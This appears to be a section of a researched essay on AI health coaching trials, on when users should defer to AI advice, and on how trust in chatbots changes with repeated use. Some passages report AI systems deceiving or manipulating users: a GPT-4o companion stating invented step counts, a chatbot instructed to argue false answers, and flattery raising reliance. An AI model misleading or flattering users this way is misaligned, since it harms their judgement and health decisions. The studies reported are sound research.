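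The trial estimates how much sending a suggestion, compared with not sending it, changes the proximal outcome shortly afterwards. Researchers can also see whether this effect varies with the weather, the time of day or how long the person has been in the study. The estimate depends on how often people are prompted, because someone who receives one message a week will probably react differently from someone who receives five a day. It also excludes moments when a prompt would be unsafe, such as when the user is driving. To find out whether people who have the app are more active after a year than people who don't, researchers still need an ordinary trial with a control group.

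HeartSteps is the best-known early example. Its app could send suggestions to 44 sedentary adults up to five times a day for six weeks, at times they had chosen. Each time, it sent a walking suggestion with probability 0.3, a suggestion to break up sitting with probability 0.3, and nothing with probability 0.4, so people received up to about three suggestions a day on average.

Averaged across both kinds, a suggestion added 35 steps to the 253 that people took in the next half hour without one, a 14% increase that narrowly missed statistical significance. Walking suggestions added 59 steps (24%), which is less than a minute of walking. Suggestions to break up sitting had no detectable effect.

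The effect of the walking suggestions fell steeply during the study. At the start, a suggestion added 271 steps, more than doubling the usual count. Since the average increase over six weeks was only 59 steps, the effect must have become very small by the end. Qian and colleagues describe one likely cause, *habituation*, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal and may eventually stop noticing it. They recommend sending no more notifications than necessary. *Testing the Effects of App-Based Motivational Messages on Physical Activity* reports that motivational text messages also increased students' steps in a six-week study, but that the effect shrank over time.

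The effect of suggestions may not always fade over time. HCPLive (2024) reported on a six-month trial of text messages for heart patients in rehabilitation. Software tailored each message to the time of day, day of the week, weather and time since enrolment. Among patients with an Apple Watch, a message raised steps over the next hour by about 10% in the first month, but this wasn't statistically significant. The effect was 1% over the next three months and 6% in the final two. The late recovery could be real, perhaps because patients needed reminders more once their supervised sessions had ended, but it only just reached significance and might be noise.

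### How much nudges do on average

A small effect for a walking prompt is consistent with research on nudges in general, once that research is corrected for publication bias. Mertens and colleagues (2022) pooled more than 200 studies of nudges in areas from food to finance and found an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations, which social scientists would call small to medium. But studies that find an effect are more likely to be published than studies that don't, and this *publication bias* inflates the average of the published ones. Maier and colleagues reanalysed the same data later that year with statistical models that correct for the bias, and found an average of 0.04, with a plausible range from 0 to 0.14.

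Some nudges may still work, because an average near zero can include a few strong nudges and many useless ones, and the studies in this collection varied a great deal. Forberger and colleagues cite an earlier review by Hummel and colleagues in which 62% of nudges had a statistically significant effect. Defaults were the strongest, with a median effect of 50%, compared with 21% for all nudges. These figures also come from published results, so they are probably too high, but the ranking makes sense because defaults work through inertia, whereas most health suggestions ask people to do something.

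In April 2026, Forberger and colleagues published a review of 94 evaluations of recommender systems and digital nudges for obesity prevention. Sixty-eight reported only positive results, but that count is poor evidence that these systems prevent obesity, even setting aside publication bias. Just seven of the evaluations were randomised controlled trials, many had fewer than 50 participants, and only 25 reported how long the intervention lasted. "Positive" could also mean many things, including that users were satisfied with the system. The reviewers chose not to grade the quality of the evidence, and they covered research only up to October 2023, so the review misses most work on language-model coaches.

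### Whether learning helps

In PEARL, a much stronger test, Google randomised 13,463 American Fitbit users to four groups for 60 days in 2024. One group received no nudges. The other three received one a day from the same library of messages, which behavioural scientists had written or checked. For one of these groups the software picked messages at random, for another it followed a fixed rule based on a survey about what stopped people exercising, and for the third it used the learning method described above.

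After a month, the learning group was walking 296 more steps a day than the group without nudges, relative to where each had started. Its lead was 218 steps over the random group and 238 over the fixed-rule group. In the second month, its lead over the group without nudges fell to 210 steps, and its leads over the other two were no longer statistically significant. Google had named four comparisons at two months as the trial's main test, and none was significant. The 210-step result came from a fifth comparison, so it should be read with some caution.

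Random and fixed-rule nudges did no better than no nudges at all. The fixed rule failed even though the survey behind it drew on an established theory of behaviour change. People who said that their surroundings made exercise difficult got more messages about opportunities nearby. Users disliked these messages more than any others, apparently because, judging by their comments, the messages often assumed that there were pavements or stairs where there weren't. The learning software instead gradually shifted towards messages about people's ability to exercise, which were among the most popular.

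The control group received no nudges, yet its average rose to 6,050 steps a day in the first month, from a starting average of about 5,600 across the trial. Spring weather may have contributed, and so may selecting people during a month of low activity. Without a control group, Google could have wrongly credited its software with roughly 400 extra steps a day. Asking users wouldn't have solved the problem, since 49% of the control group members who answered the exit survey said they would recommend the nudges to friends or family, although they had never received one.

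In the second month, differences between individuals in PEARL had a standard deviation of about 2,000 steps, so a lead of 210 steps, or about two minutes of walking a day, is an effect of about 0.1. That is well below Mertens's average and within the range that Maier and colleagues found plausible. Over a large population, it could still be worthwhile, as the PEARL team argues, if people kept it up. But the trial lasted only two months, and the effect had already shrunk by the second. The analysis also covered only the 7,711 people who met the step limit at the start and kept recording data, 86% of whom were women. *Causal DAG-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Long-Term Physical Activity Maintenance* describes a planned trial, ADAPT, which should provide more evidence on whether such effects last, since it will follow 150 heart patients for about 36 weeks.

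### Coaches that converse

Language models can remove one weakness of PEARL, its fixed stock of messages. In *Tailored Behavior-Change Messaging for Physical Activity* (2025), a bandit chooses the type of message, such as a suggestion that users track their activity, and a language model writes it to fit the user's day. Someone who reports a late and unproductive start gets a message that mentions it and suggests writing down any walking or stretching they have done so far.

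Better messages don't necessarily lead to more exercise. In a four-week trial of a language-model coach, *Bloom* (2025) found that participants across the treatment and control groups exercised 13 minutes a day more than before the study. The treatment group's increase was about 2 minutes smaller than the control group's, but the true difference could be anything from 12 minutes less to 8 minutes more. People with the coach made more varied and more personal exercise plans. Their activity also held up slightly better over the four weeks, though this difference could easily be chance. The trial was too small to show whether the better plans made people more active.

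*Supplementary Information C*, an appendix to a review of AI and physical activity, summarises a longer trial with a similarly uncertain result. The trial compared a coaching app for people monitoring their blood pressure with an app that only tracked readings. After six months, the coaching group reported about 27 more minutes of exercise a week than the tracking group, but the margin of error ran from 5 minutes less to 59 minutes more.

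Silacci, Cherubini and colleagues (2026), in *When Workout Buddies Are Virtual*, ran a longer trial with worse results for the technology. They randomised 280 students in Lausanne to exercise alone, with a human partner, or with "Alex", an exercise companion running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Alex appeared as a human figure for some students and as a cyborg for others. It answered messages at any time and wrote first if a student had been silent for a day. It also reported fictitious daily step counts of its own, generated by the model to keep the student slightly challenged. The students knew that Alex was an AI, and one dismissed its step counts as "arbitrary numbers".

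Students with Alex did not walk more than students on their own. Steps fell in every group over the three months, which ran from late October through the winter exams, but they fell about twice as much in the Alex groups. Students still felt a much stronger bond with Alex (about 4 to 4.5 out of 7) than others did with their human partners (about 2.6). Alex always replied, while human partners often didn't. A developer who judged the trial by how much users liked the companion would have considered it a success.

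The step results need some caution because only 128 of the 280 students supplied data for the full six months, and the trial was too small to detect modest effects reliably. A newer model than GPT-4o might give more useful advice, but it isn't clear that poor advice was the problem. The students needed time and a reason to walk during their exams, and some complained that Alex kept encouraging them when they had neither.

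### Plans that nobody has followed yet

Google has since tried to make coaching more precise by predicting the effects of changes in a user's habits. In November 2026, Lee, Esmaeilpour and colleagues, a different team from PEARL's, described a system that simulates the next 12 weeks of someone's sensor readings under different amounts of walking, sleep and cardio exercise. They trained the simulator on the records of about 97,000 people. The software ranks the changes by how much they should improve the user's "health age" and how far they depart from the user's normal behaviour, and a language model turns the highest-ranked changes into a plan.

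Five professional lifestyle coaches compared these plans with plans that the same language model wrote from past data alone. Over 49 cases, they preferred the simulation-based plan 71% of the time, and they expected people to stick to it better about as often. Five clinicians judged nearly all plans of both kinds to be within safe limits for exercise intensity.

The study used old records and measured how experts rated the plans. Nobody received a plan, so the study could not show any effect on behaviour or health. Part of the simulation-based plans' advantage was also built into the comparison. The coaches' scores differed most on whether a plan contrasted the benefits of changing with the results of carrying on as before, where 74% approved of the simulation-based plans and 6% of the others. Only the simulation-based system had been given a forecast to use in that contrast.

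The reviewers found two kinds of mistake. Some plans recommended even more walking to people who were already very active but slept too little. Others predicted that high-risk users would lower their health age by four or five years within 12 weeks, which clinicians thought too optimistic.

Health age is itself a proxy, though a better one than app use. In a separate group of over 14,000 people, those whose health age was high for their actual age were somewhat more likely to develop heart disease, diabetes or high blood pressure. But adding health age to age, sex and body mass index barely improved the predictions. The score for ranking people by risk, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.649 to 0.654. Because the formula counts steps, sleep and active minutes directly, a user who walks more will usually see their health age fall, whether or not their heart has benefited yet.

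## Deference: when following a suggestion is reasonable

The small effects in trials such as HeartSteps and PEARL suggest that users disregard many of their apps' suggestions. Whether this hurts or helps them depends on how good the suggestions are. Few users can test each suggestion, so they need to know when it makes sense to follow one without thinking it over.

*Deference* means acting on a suggestion because the system made it, without weighing its merits. Several other responses look the same from outside. Suppose four people get the message "Go to bed 40 minutes earlier tonight" and follow it. Anna looks at her week, sees five short nights and a race on Sunday, and agrees. Ben was undecided between bed and a film, and the message leads him to choose bed. Chloe goes because the app told her to. After months of going to bed when his phone buzzes, Dev no longer reads the message.

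Only Chloe defers. Anna agrees with the suggestion, Ben gives it some weight, and Dev acts from habit. Their responses would differ if a software fault caused them all to be sent a message to go to bed at six in the evening. Anna would find nothing in her week to justify it, and Ben would prefer to do something else. Chloe would go to bed if she deferred completely. Dev might go too, or he might notice the odd hour and read the message properly.

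Chloe doesn't weigh tonight's suggestion, but she isn't necessarily being thoughtless. She may have excellent reasons to rely on this app in general, such as good results in independent tests.

People can also agree with an adviser's conclusion but dislike its reasons, or the reverse. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, gave 121 people three chatbot advisers for eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for the children. When choosing whom to ask, participants most often picked the adviser that argued from values they held but recommended the option those values seemed to count against (40% of choices). But people's willingness to ask for advice is poor evidence that they would defer to it. The share of participants who rejected all three advisers was 12% when the adviser would only be consulted and 38% when it would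 act on their behalf.

### Raz's account of authority

In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz asks how anyone could be justified in subjecting their will to someone else's. Raz's answer, the *service conception*, is that an authority must serve the people who follow it. *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability* (Placani, 2021) lays out the parts of the theory.

A runner with a torn calf muscle wants to race in the spring and avoid tearing the muscle again. These reasons apply to her whether or not anyone advises her. Under Raz's *normal justification thesis*, a physiotherapist has authority over her training if she is likely to act better on those reasons by treating the physiotherapist's instructions as binding than by working out a plan herself. The instructions should also rest mainly on reasons that already apply to her. An instruction not to run for two weeks, for example,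 should be based on the state of her calf rather than the clinic's wish to sell her more appointments.

Raz also holds that the instruction replaces the runner's reasons rather than being added to them. The physiotherapist already considered the spring race when deciding on two weeks, so if the runner now weighs the race against the instruction, she counts it twice. Raz compares the instruction to a court's verdict, after which the parties can't argue the same case again. But the instruction replaces only the reasons that the physiotherapist was supposed to consider, so the runner may still run if her house catches fire.

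Two further conditions limit when deference is reasonable. First, getting the matter right must be more important than deciding for oneself. A calf injury probably meets this condition, but whether to have another round of chemotherapy for two more months of life may not, however good the adviser. Second, people must be able to find out that the adviser meets these conditions. Otherwise, Raz writes, belief in its authority is "haphazard".

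Placani doubts that people can find out whether following a suggestion helps them act better on their own reasons, partly because it is unclear what acting better on them means. Someone who wants to be healthier but also loves long dinners with friends may be unable to tell whether a strict meal plan has served those reasons. This is a fair objection to deferring about a whole way of eating, but it has less force when the question is narrow and has a clear answer, such as whether two medicines are safe together.

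Raz was writing about practical authorities such as governments. No one has a duty to obey a watch, but the idea of replacing one's own reasons also applies to advice. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, rejects the view that a reliable AI system's output should replace the user's own reasons for a belief, and instead treats the output as one reason among others, though often a weighty one.

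### The case for deferring

At full strength, the argument for deferring to a health suggestion goes like this:

1. The system is more accurate than the user on this question.
2. The user can tell when it is not.
3. The system aims at the user's good.
4. Checking the suggestion costs more than the errors it would catch.
5. Deferring now does not weaken the user's later judgement.

Therefore, the user does best to follow the suggestion without weighing it.

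To see how strong the argument from accuracy is, take a yes-or-no question, such as whether to see a doctor about a rash this week. Suppose the system answers correctly 90% of the time and the user 70%, and that their mistakes are unrelated. In 100 cases, both will be right in 63 and both wrong in 3. They will disagree in the other 34, and the system will be right in 27 of those and the user in 7.

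A user who always follows the system gets 90 cases right, while one who goes with their own view in half of the disagreements gets only 80. Philosophers call this the *track-record argument*. According to Lange, any compromise between one's own judgement and a better one risks lowering accuracy.

The user can do better than 90 only by spotting the system's errors. A user who recognises 4 of the 7 cases where they are right and the system is wrong, and otherwise follows it, gets 94. But if the same suspicion also leads them to reject 5 of the system's 27 correct answers, they get 89, which is worse than if they had always followed the system. Overruling the system improves the user's score only if more than half of their objections are right.

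Ignoring good advice is harmful too. In this example, a user who never listens to the system makes 30 mistakes, and the system would have prevented 27 of them. Someone who distrusts chatbots, and so treats a blood clot in the leg as a pulled muscle, could die of a mistake that a chatbot would have caught. The harm is greatest for people who can't easily see a doctor, because without the chatbot's advice they may have to guess.

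### Accuracy alone and accuracy with a user

The 90% in this example is the accuracy of the advice the user receives. Developers more often report how accurate a model is when given the full facts of a case, and the two figures can differ widely.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, measured the gap in a randomised trial at Oxford with 1,298 people in the UK. Each participant imagined being the patient in one or two of ten medical scenarios. One scenario, described in *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026), involved a new mother who was constantly out of breath and exhausted. Participants chose among five levels of care, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had in mind. Three doctors had agreed on the right level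 of care for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Some participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all language models from 2024. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

Given the full text of a scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%. These users did worse than the control group, whose odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. The models alone identified the right level of care 56.3% of the time. Their users did so less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group.

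The models' accuracy therefore depended heavily on the question. They were excellent at naming conditions, but even with all the facts, they were wrong in more than four cases out of ten about whether to go to hospital, which is what a worried person at home mainly needs to know.

Users often left out facts that the model needed. The researchers read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 7 of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors learn to draw out such details. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which doctors made a diagnosis from the referral letter and the patient's account, and it matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases.

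Wording also affected the model's advice. Two participants sent it very similar descriptions of a bleed around the brain. It told one to lie down in a dark room and correctly told the other to seek emergency care.

Current models have more medical knowledge than those of 2024, but it isn't clear how much this helps users. Bean and colleagues found that a model's score on exam questions was a poor guide to how well its users did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on exam questions about a condition while fewer than 20% of its users got the matching scenario right.

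*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* also describes a test of a newer product, ChatGPT Health. In more than half of the emergencies, the product recommended seeing someone within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the scenario included relatives or friends who played down the symptoms, which is worrying because relatives often do this. However, *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) argues that such failure rates depend partly on the format of the test. If so, real users might get better or worse advice than the product gave in the test, depending on how they describe their problem.

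### Whether users can spot a bad answer

Bean and colleagues' trial also tested whether users could tell good suggestions from bad. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants then listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were correct. Picking at random from the models' suggestions would have been correct about 34% of the time, so participants' judgement added very little.

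Participants also discarded good advice. Depending on the model, a relevant condition came up in 66% to 73% of conversations, but it appeared in only about a third of participants' final answers. Roughly half the people who were shown a right answer left it out. Listing every condition the model mentioned would have doubled their score, although the scoring favoured long lists because it didn't penalise wrong entries. Users couldn't tell when the model was wrong, which undermines the case for deferring, but weighing the suggestions for themselves did them little good either.

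Some participants judged suggestions by the wrong signs, such as one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident". Lange points out that people can question a human expert who hesitates or contradicts themselves, but argues that AI systems lack such clear signs of failure. A chatbot can write "I'm not sure", but that helps only if it does so more often when it is wrong. Another participant used a better method, which was to hold back a symptom and see whether the suggested conditions would account for it.

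Medical training doesn't remove the difficulty. Bean and colleagues cite a study in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and another in which a language model improved physicians' diagnoses only marginally. In both studies, the AI did better alone than the doctors did with its help. These results are weak evidence about how patients behave, because clinicians know far more than patients but also have firmer opinions to defend.

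In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested how well laypeople judge short written answers to medical questions. They took 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients, and generated a second set of answers with GPT-3, an early language model. Four doctors then rated the accuracy of GPT-3's answers. The experiment most relevant here involved 100 of the study's 300 lay participants. The 96 who passed the screening rated a selection of answers without knowing their source.

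| Answer | Judged valid | Trust (1 to 5) | Would follow (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| GPT-3, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

The doctors' low marks may reflect how their answers were written. Participants found them harder to understand, and some were full of typing errors. The two rows for GPT-3 are more informative. The GPT-3 answers that doctors judged less accurate scored only 8 percentage points lower in perceived validity and 0.15 points lower in willingness to follow them, and the differences in willingness were not statistically significant.

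However, "low accuracy" didn't always mean wrong. An answer fell into that group if, for example, three doctors answered "Maybe" to whether it was accurate and the fourth answered "Yes". Participants were also only imagining that they had the complaint, and couldn't ask a follow-up question. GPT-3 is long out of date, and newer models make fewer mistakes, but this matters less than it seems because the study tested the readers, and newer models' mistakes are at least as well written.

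### How readily people follow personal advice

Neither study observed people acting on advice about their own lives. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, asked people what they had done. In July 2025, 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, each talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes.

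The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. In eight of them, participants discussed a problem of their own with their health, career or relationships. These eight groups covered every combination of three settings: whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they called for concrete actions, and whether the model received the participant's personal details. The ninth group, the control, chatted about hobbies. About 95% of participants returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

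In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had followed the chatbot's suggestions, compared with 59.5% in the control group. The control group's chats about hobbies also produced suggestions, so its figure gives a rough idea of how many people follow a chatbot's tips, or say they do, when the subject is light. Of the three settings, only access to personal details made a difference, raising the figure from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but this model had only a questionnaire, while commercial health coaches have months of data on each user.

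The researchers also asked whether people were more careful when more was at stake. Software rated the main piece of advice in each conversation by how consequential it was, how hard it would be to reverse and how long it would take. People were not detectably less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher, and more than 60% followed even the highest-stakes advice. People with the most severe problems followed advice least often, but 62% of them still did.

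Luettgau and colleagues conclude that users don't adjust their reliance to the possible consequences, but the data support a weaker conclusion. The best estimate was that users were slightly less likely to follow advice as the stakes rose, and the margin of error only just included no change. The researchers also didn't vary the stakes experimentally, so people who received high-stakes advice may have differed in other ways, such as being more determined to change something.

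More importantly, the trial measured reliance, which includes agreement as well as deference. Some of the 76% may have thought hard about the advice and found it sensible, as Anna did. The trial doesn't show how many, because nobody asked participants whether they had weighed the advice or checked it elsewhere.

The trial also cannot show whether users recognise bad advice, since they received almost none. A filter screened every message and replaced any that looked harmful. Without it, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one potentially harmful message. Removing these messages was right, but it meant that following the advice was rarely a mistake, so it would be unfair to call people over-reliant for accepting advice that professionals considered safe.

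To train the filter, the researchers asked clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors to rate how harmful sample pieces of advice were. Their agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.35 depending on the subject, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This suggests that bad advice is hard to spot even for professionals, and users are unlikely to do better.

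The trial also relied on participants' reports of their own behaviour, and some may have claimed to follow the advice because they thought the researchers wanted them to. Each participant had only one conversation, so the trial didn't test what happens as trust changes over repeated use.

### What following gains and what checking costs

Following advice is worth the risk only if it does some good. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem felt slightly worse than those who had discussed a hobby. That difference had disappeared by the follow-up, and the advice groups had no lasting gain in well-being over the control group. Participants who followed advice did report more improvement than those who didn't, but this was equally true of people who had followed tips about hobbies. The most likely explanation is that people who are ready to change something both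 act on advice and feel better.

This is a disappointing result for personal advice from a general chatbot, though it doesn't show that the advice was useless. The measure combined questionnaires on mood, sleep, work and social life over two or three weeks. If the model persuaded someone to book an overdue cancer screening, the benefit wouldn't appear in those answers.

Checking also has a price, which is easy to forget when urging people to think critically. A check is worth making when

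*p* × *q* × *L* > *c*,

where *p* is the chance that the suggestion is wrong, *q* is the chance that the check would reveal it, *L* is the loss from following a wrong suggestion, and *c* is the cost of the check.

Suppose the bedtime message is wrong 30% of the time, and a wrong message makes Chloe lose 40 minutes of a pleasant evening. Spending ten minutes with last week's sleep data would reveal half of those errors. Checking would then save her 0.3 × 0.5 × 40 = 6 minutes on average but take 10, so she is right not to check.

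Suppose a chatbot tells a man with chest pain that he has probably strained a muscle and should rest. Suppose also that it is wrong 2% of the time, that a half-hour call to a nurse would catch 90% of those errors, and that an untreated heart attack would shorten his life by 10,000 hours, a little over a year. The half-hour call would save him 0.02 × 0.9 × 10,000 = 180 hours on average, so he should make it, even though the chatbot is far more reliable about his chest than the app is about bedtime.

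So checking takes more effort than it's worth for many everyday suggestions, but is well worth it for a few serious ones. People who reasoned this way would check more as the stakes rose, but they might follow the advice just as often if the checks mostly confirmed it. That is another reason not to read too much into the flat rate of following advice in Luettgau and colleagues' trial. A more direct sign of trouble is KFF's finding that about four in ten people who had asked AI for physical health advice didn't follow up with a doctor or other provider. Some of them will have asked about minor matters such as stretching, but others may have asked about potentially serious symptoms such as chest pain.

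Neither calculation includes the system's aims. If the developer rewards the software for getting users to open the app, its suggestions rest partly on reasons that aren't the user's own, even if they have a good record on accuracy. On Raz's account, such a system could still deserve to be followed if users did better with it than without it, but they would have to judge that from results, not from the company's good intentions.

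### What happens to the user's own judgement

Deferring to suggestions might make a person's own judgement worse over time. The closest evidence about ordinary users comes from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude. Without reading users' messages themselves, the researchers used software to search 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025 for those that could give users false beliefs, replace their value judgements, or take over decisions that depend on their values. They call this *disempowerment potential*.

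About 5% of conversations on health and wellness showed moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, compared with about 8% for relationships and lifestyle and below 1% for software development. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of all conversations.

The study also found signs that the harm had happened, in 0.048% of conversations for false beliefs and in 0.018% for actions, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and later regretting it. One typical remark was "I should have listened to my own intuition". These rates are probably too low, because users who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so.

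The 5% figure is less certain than it looks. A Claude model graded the conversations as none, mild, moderate or severe. Its grades were within one step of human raters' grades more than 95% of the time, but a one-step difference between "mild" and "moderate" changes whether a conversation counts.

Even a perfect count wouldn't show that users' judgement had weakened. Sharma and colleagues say they measure what happens to a person in a conversation, not what the person can still do without help. They don't treat deference as harmful in itself, and they accept some loss of skill as harmless, such as GPS users no longer being able to navigate by the stars. They also analysed each conversation separately, so their method would miss it if a person who asked Claude about every headache in January had become a worse judge of headaches by June.

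One group of users asked for the exact wording of romantic messages, sent them almost unchanged, and came straight back for the next one. According to the study, they did not develop any ability to write their own. Something similar could happen with health suggestions, with someone asking before every meal whether they may eat it.

In health care, concern about fading skills has centred on clinicians. Lange warns of "expertise atrophy", and gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI diagnosis without knowing which features of the case led to it. Doctors have a trained skill to lose, and researchers can test it with and without the software. Results from clinicians can't settle what happens to patients, who never learned to read a scan. Patients could lose more ordinary abilities, such as noticing that they are tired or that a pain is unlike their usual one. The Oxford trial, the AI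 Security Institute trial and the Anthropic study did not test for this, because none measured users' unaided judgement before and after a period of relying on AI.

How much it matters to lose a skill depends on the skill. People don't need to be able to add up their own sleep debt, but someone who no longer notices an unusual pain has lost an ability that might have helped them recognize that the chatbot was wrong. If deferring weakens that ability, it also removes one of the conditions that made deferring reasonable.

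Users may not notice such a loss, and may even enjoy the conversations that cause it. Sharma and colleagues found that people gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential. In an exploratory analysis, Luettgau and colleagues found that people were more likely to follow advice when the conversation contained more flattery. A developer who trains a coach on users' ratings could therefore make users more likely to defer to it without improving its advice.

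### Deferring by default

The full argument for deference fails for chatbots that assess symptoms, mainly because users are so bad at telling when the answer is wrong. Weaker policies may still be reasonable, and Lange proposes one. Users should defer to a system with a proven advantage unless one of four things is true:

- The question lies outside the area in which the system has proved itself.
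- There is evidence that the system is biased or keeps making errors.
- A human or AI adviser of similar reliability disagrees.
- The user knows something relevant that the system has probably not considered.

Users can apply these exceptions more easily than they can judge the suggestion itself. Someone whose watch recommends hill rides doesn't need to understand exercise science to realise that it has no information about their knee injury. But a person with a sudden headache will seldom know whether anyone has tested the chatbot on headaches, or on conversations with people like them. The exceptions also won't help users spot a plausible wrong answer when they have no second opinion, as was the case for the participant who was told to lie down in a dark room.

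*Against Deference to Authority* defends a different policy. It argues that a habit of obeying the state automatically, which people can break when something seems wrong, is likely to lead to better results than treating the state's commands as replacing their own reasons. Dev's bedtime routine is a habit of this kind. It takes him no effort on ordinary nights, and he can ignore the buzz when he has guests. The policy suits suggestions that come often and do little damage when they are wrong, such as reminders to stand up or go to bed.

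It doesn't suit a first bout of chest pain, where there is no routine to fall back on and one error may be too many. How much a user checks the advice should then depend on whether it says to seek care or to wait, because an unnecessary hospital visit takes an afternoon, while wrongly staying at home may be fatal. A user who can't judge the answer can still follow advice to seek urgent care straight away, and ask a nurse or doctor before acting on advice to wait. Some of the burden of that caution would fall on hospitals. Bean and colleagues warn that chatbots could flood health services with unnecessary visits, though they found no significant sign of this in their trial.

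## How trust in an AI adviser changes with repeated use

Many people assume that an automated adviser has to earn its users' trust. On this view, a new user of a sleep coach is wary at first. The coach suggests an earlier bedtime, and the user wakes up rested. After a few such successes, the user follows its suggestions without much thought. If this is right, a run of good early suggestions could lead people to accept a bad one later.

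Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, similarly predicted that people would distrust a chatbot at first and defer to it only once it had proved accurate. Their results mostly contradicted this prediction.

### Trust before the first suggestion

Users trust or distrust a system to some degree before it gives them advice. *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust* (Nourani, King and Ragan, 2020) cites a 2015 review by Hoff and Bashir as finding that what people know about an automated system beforehand can influence their initial trust in it. The trust that comes from using the system is called *learned trust*.

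Users' initial trust in a health product often depends on who endorses it. In *Users' Perceptions and Trust in AI in Direct-to-Consumer mHealth*, several app users said that a doctor's endorsement would make them trust an app more, and one said the same of approval by the US Food and Drug Administration. Price can also affect trust. In *Wearing Trust*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2026) interviewed 31 people in China aged 61 to 76 who had used health wearables for at least four months. One had chosen a device costing over 300 yuan instead of one costing over 70 because "something that cheap can't really measure accurately". Price is a weaker sign of quality than an endorsement because it may reflect only what the company thinks it can charge, not anyone's judgement of the product.

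Lee and See argued in a 2004 paper, which Jones and colleagues cite, that trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Studies that only measure how much users say they trust a system can therefore miss how much they rely on it.

### A chatbot that is always right, or always wrong

In the first of four experiments, Jones and colleagues gave 123 American psychology students 30 two-choice questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Each student then discussed five of the questions with a GPT-4.5 chatbot. The students didn't know that the researchers had told the chatbot which answer to argue for.

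In the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never, depending on the student's group. After each conversation, students answered the question again and then saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the chatbot always disagreed with the student's original answer, and it was right about half the time.

When the always-right chatbot disagreed with students, 80% of them changed their minds in the first conversation and 95% in the fourth. This fits the idea that early successes win people over, but the chatbot disagreed with only about 21 of these students in each conversation, so the rise amounts to about three people. The changes were larger in the other groups, where the share who changed their minds fell from 77% to 54% with the half-right chatbot and from 56% to 35% with the always-wrong one.

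The always-right chatbot persuaded 96% of students on final trials where it argued for a false answer. The half-right chatbot persuaded 71%, which suggests that a perfect record made students easier to mislead. But even the always-wrong chatbot persuaded 61% of students on its final trial, just after they had seen it fail four times. Students rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7, which means many relied on it without trusting it.

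Part of the explanation is that the student was very unsure about the final question. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% of students would have switched answers by chance. Someone who is guessing has little reason to resist a fluent argument, even from a poor source.

The second experiment repeated the first with 128 other students and no outcome feedback. This time, the chatbot's record made no difference in the final trial, and students' reliance didn't change systematically over the first four conversations.

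The students could still recognise some false claims. In their first conversation, the chatbot persuaded 88% of the students it disagreed with when it argued for the truth and 54% when it argued for a falsehood. But students who resisted a false claim didn't become more sceptical of the chatbot. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

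In the third experiment, the researchers randomly assigned 420 students to receive feedback or not. They also made the final test harder for the chatbot, which had to talk each student out of the correct answer they were most confident about. The table shows how often the chatbot changed people's minds in the final conversation of each experiment, including the fourth, described below.

| Experiment | Final question | Feedback | Always right before | Half right before | Always wrong before |
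|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Student unsure | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | Student unsure | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Student sure and correct | Yes | 67% | not tested | 21% |
| 3 | Student sure and correct | No | 38% | not tested | 48% |
| 4 | Participant sure, correct or not | Yes | 90% | 55% | not tested |

In the third experiment, the always-wrong chatbot persuaded more students than the always-right one when there was no feedback, though the difference could easily be chance. With feedback, a good record more than tripled the chatbot's success at persuading students.

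Some students in the third experiment got a one-line hint instead of a conversation. The hint named an answer and gave no reasons, much like a watch notification. On the final trial, hints persuaded 17% of students and conversations persuaded 42%. When students got feedback, a good record also made hints more persuasive. Hints persuaded 25% of students after four right answers and 6% after four wrong ones. People can apparently learn that a source is reliable without any rapport with it.

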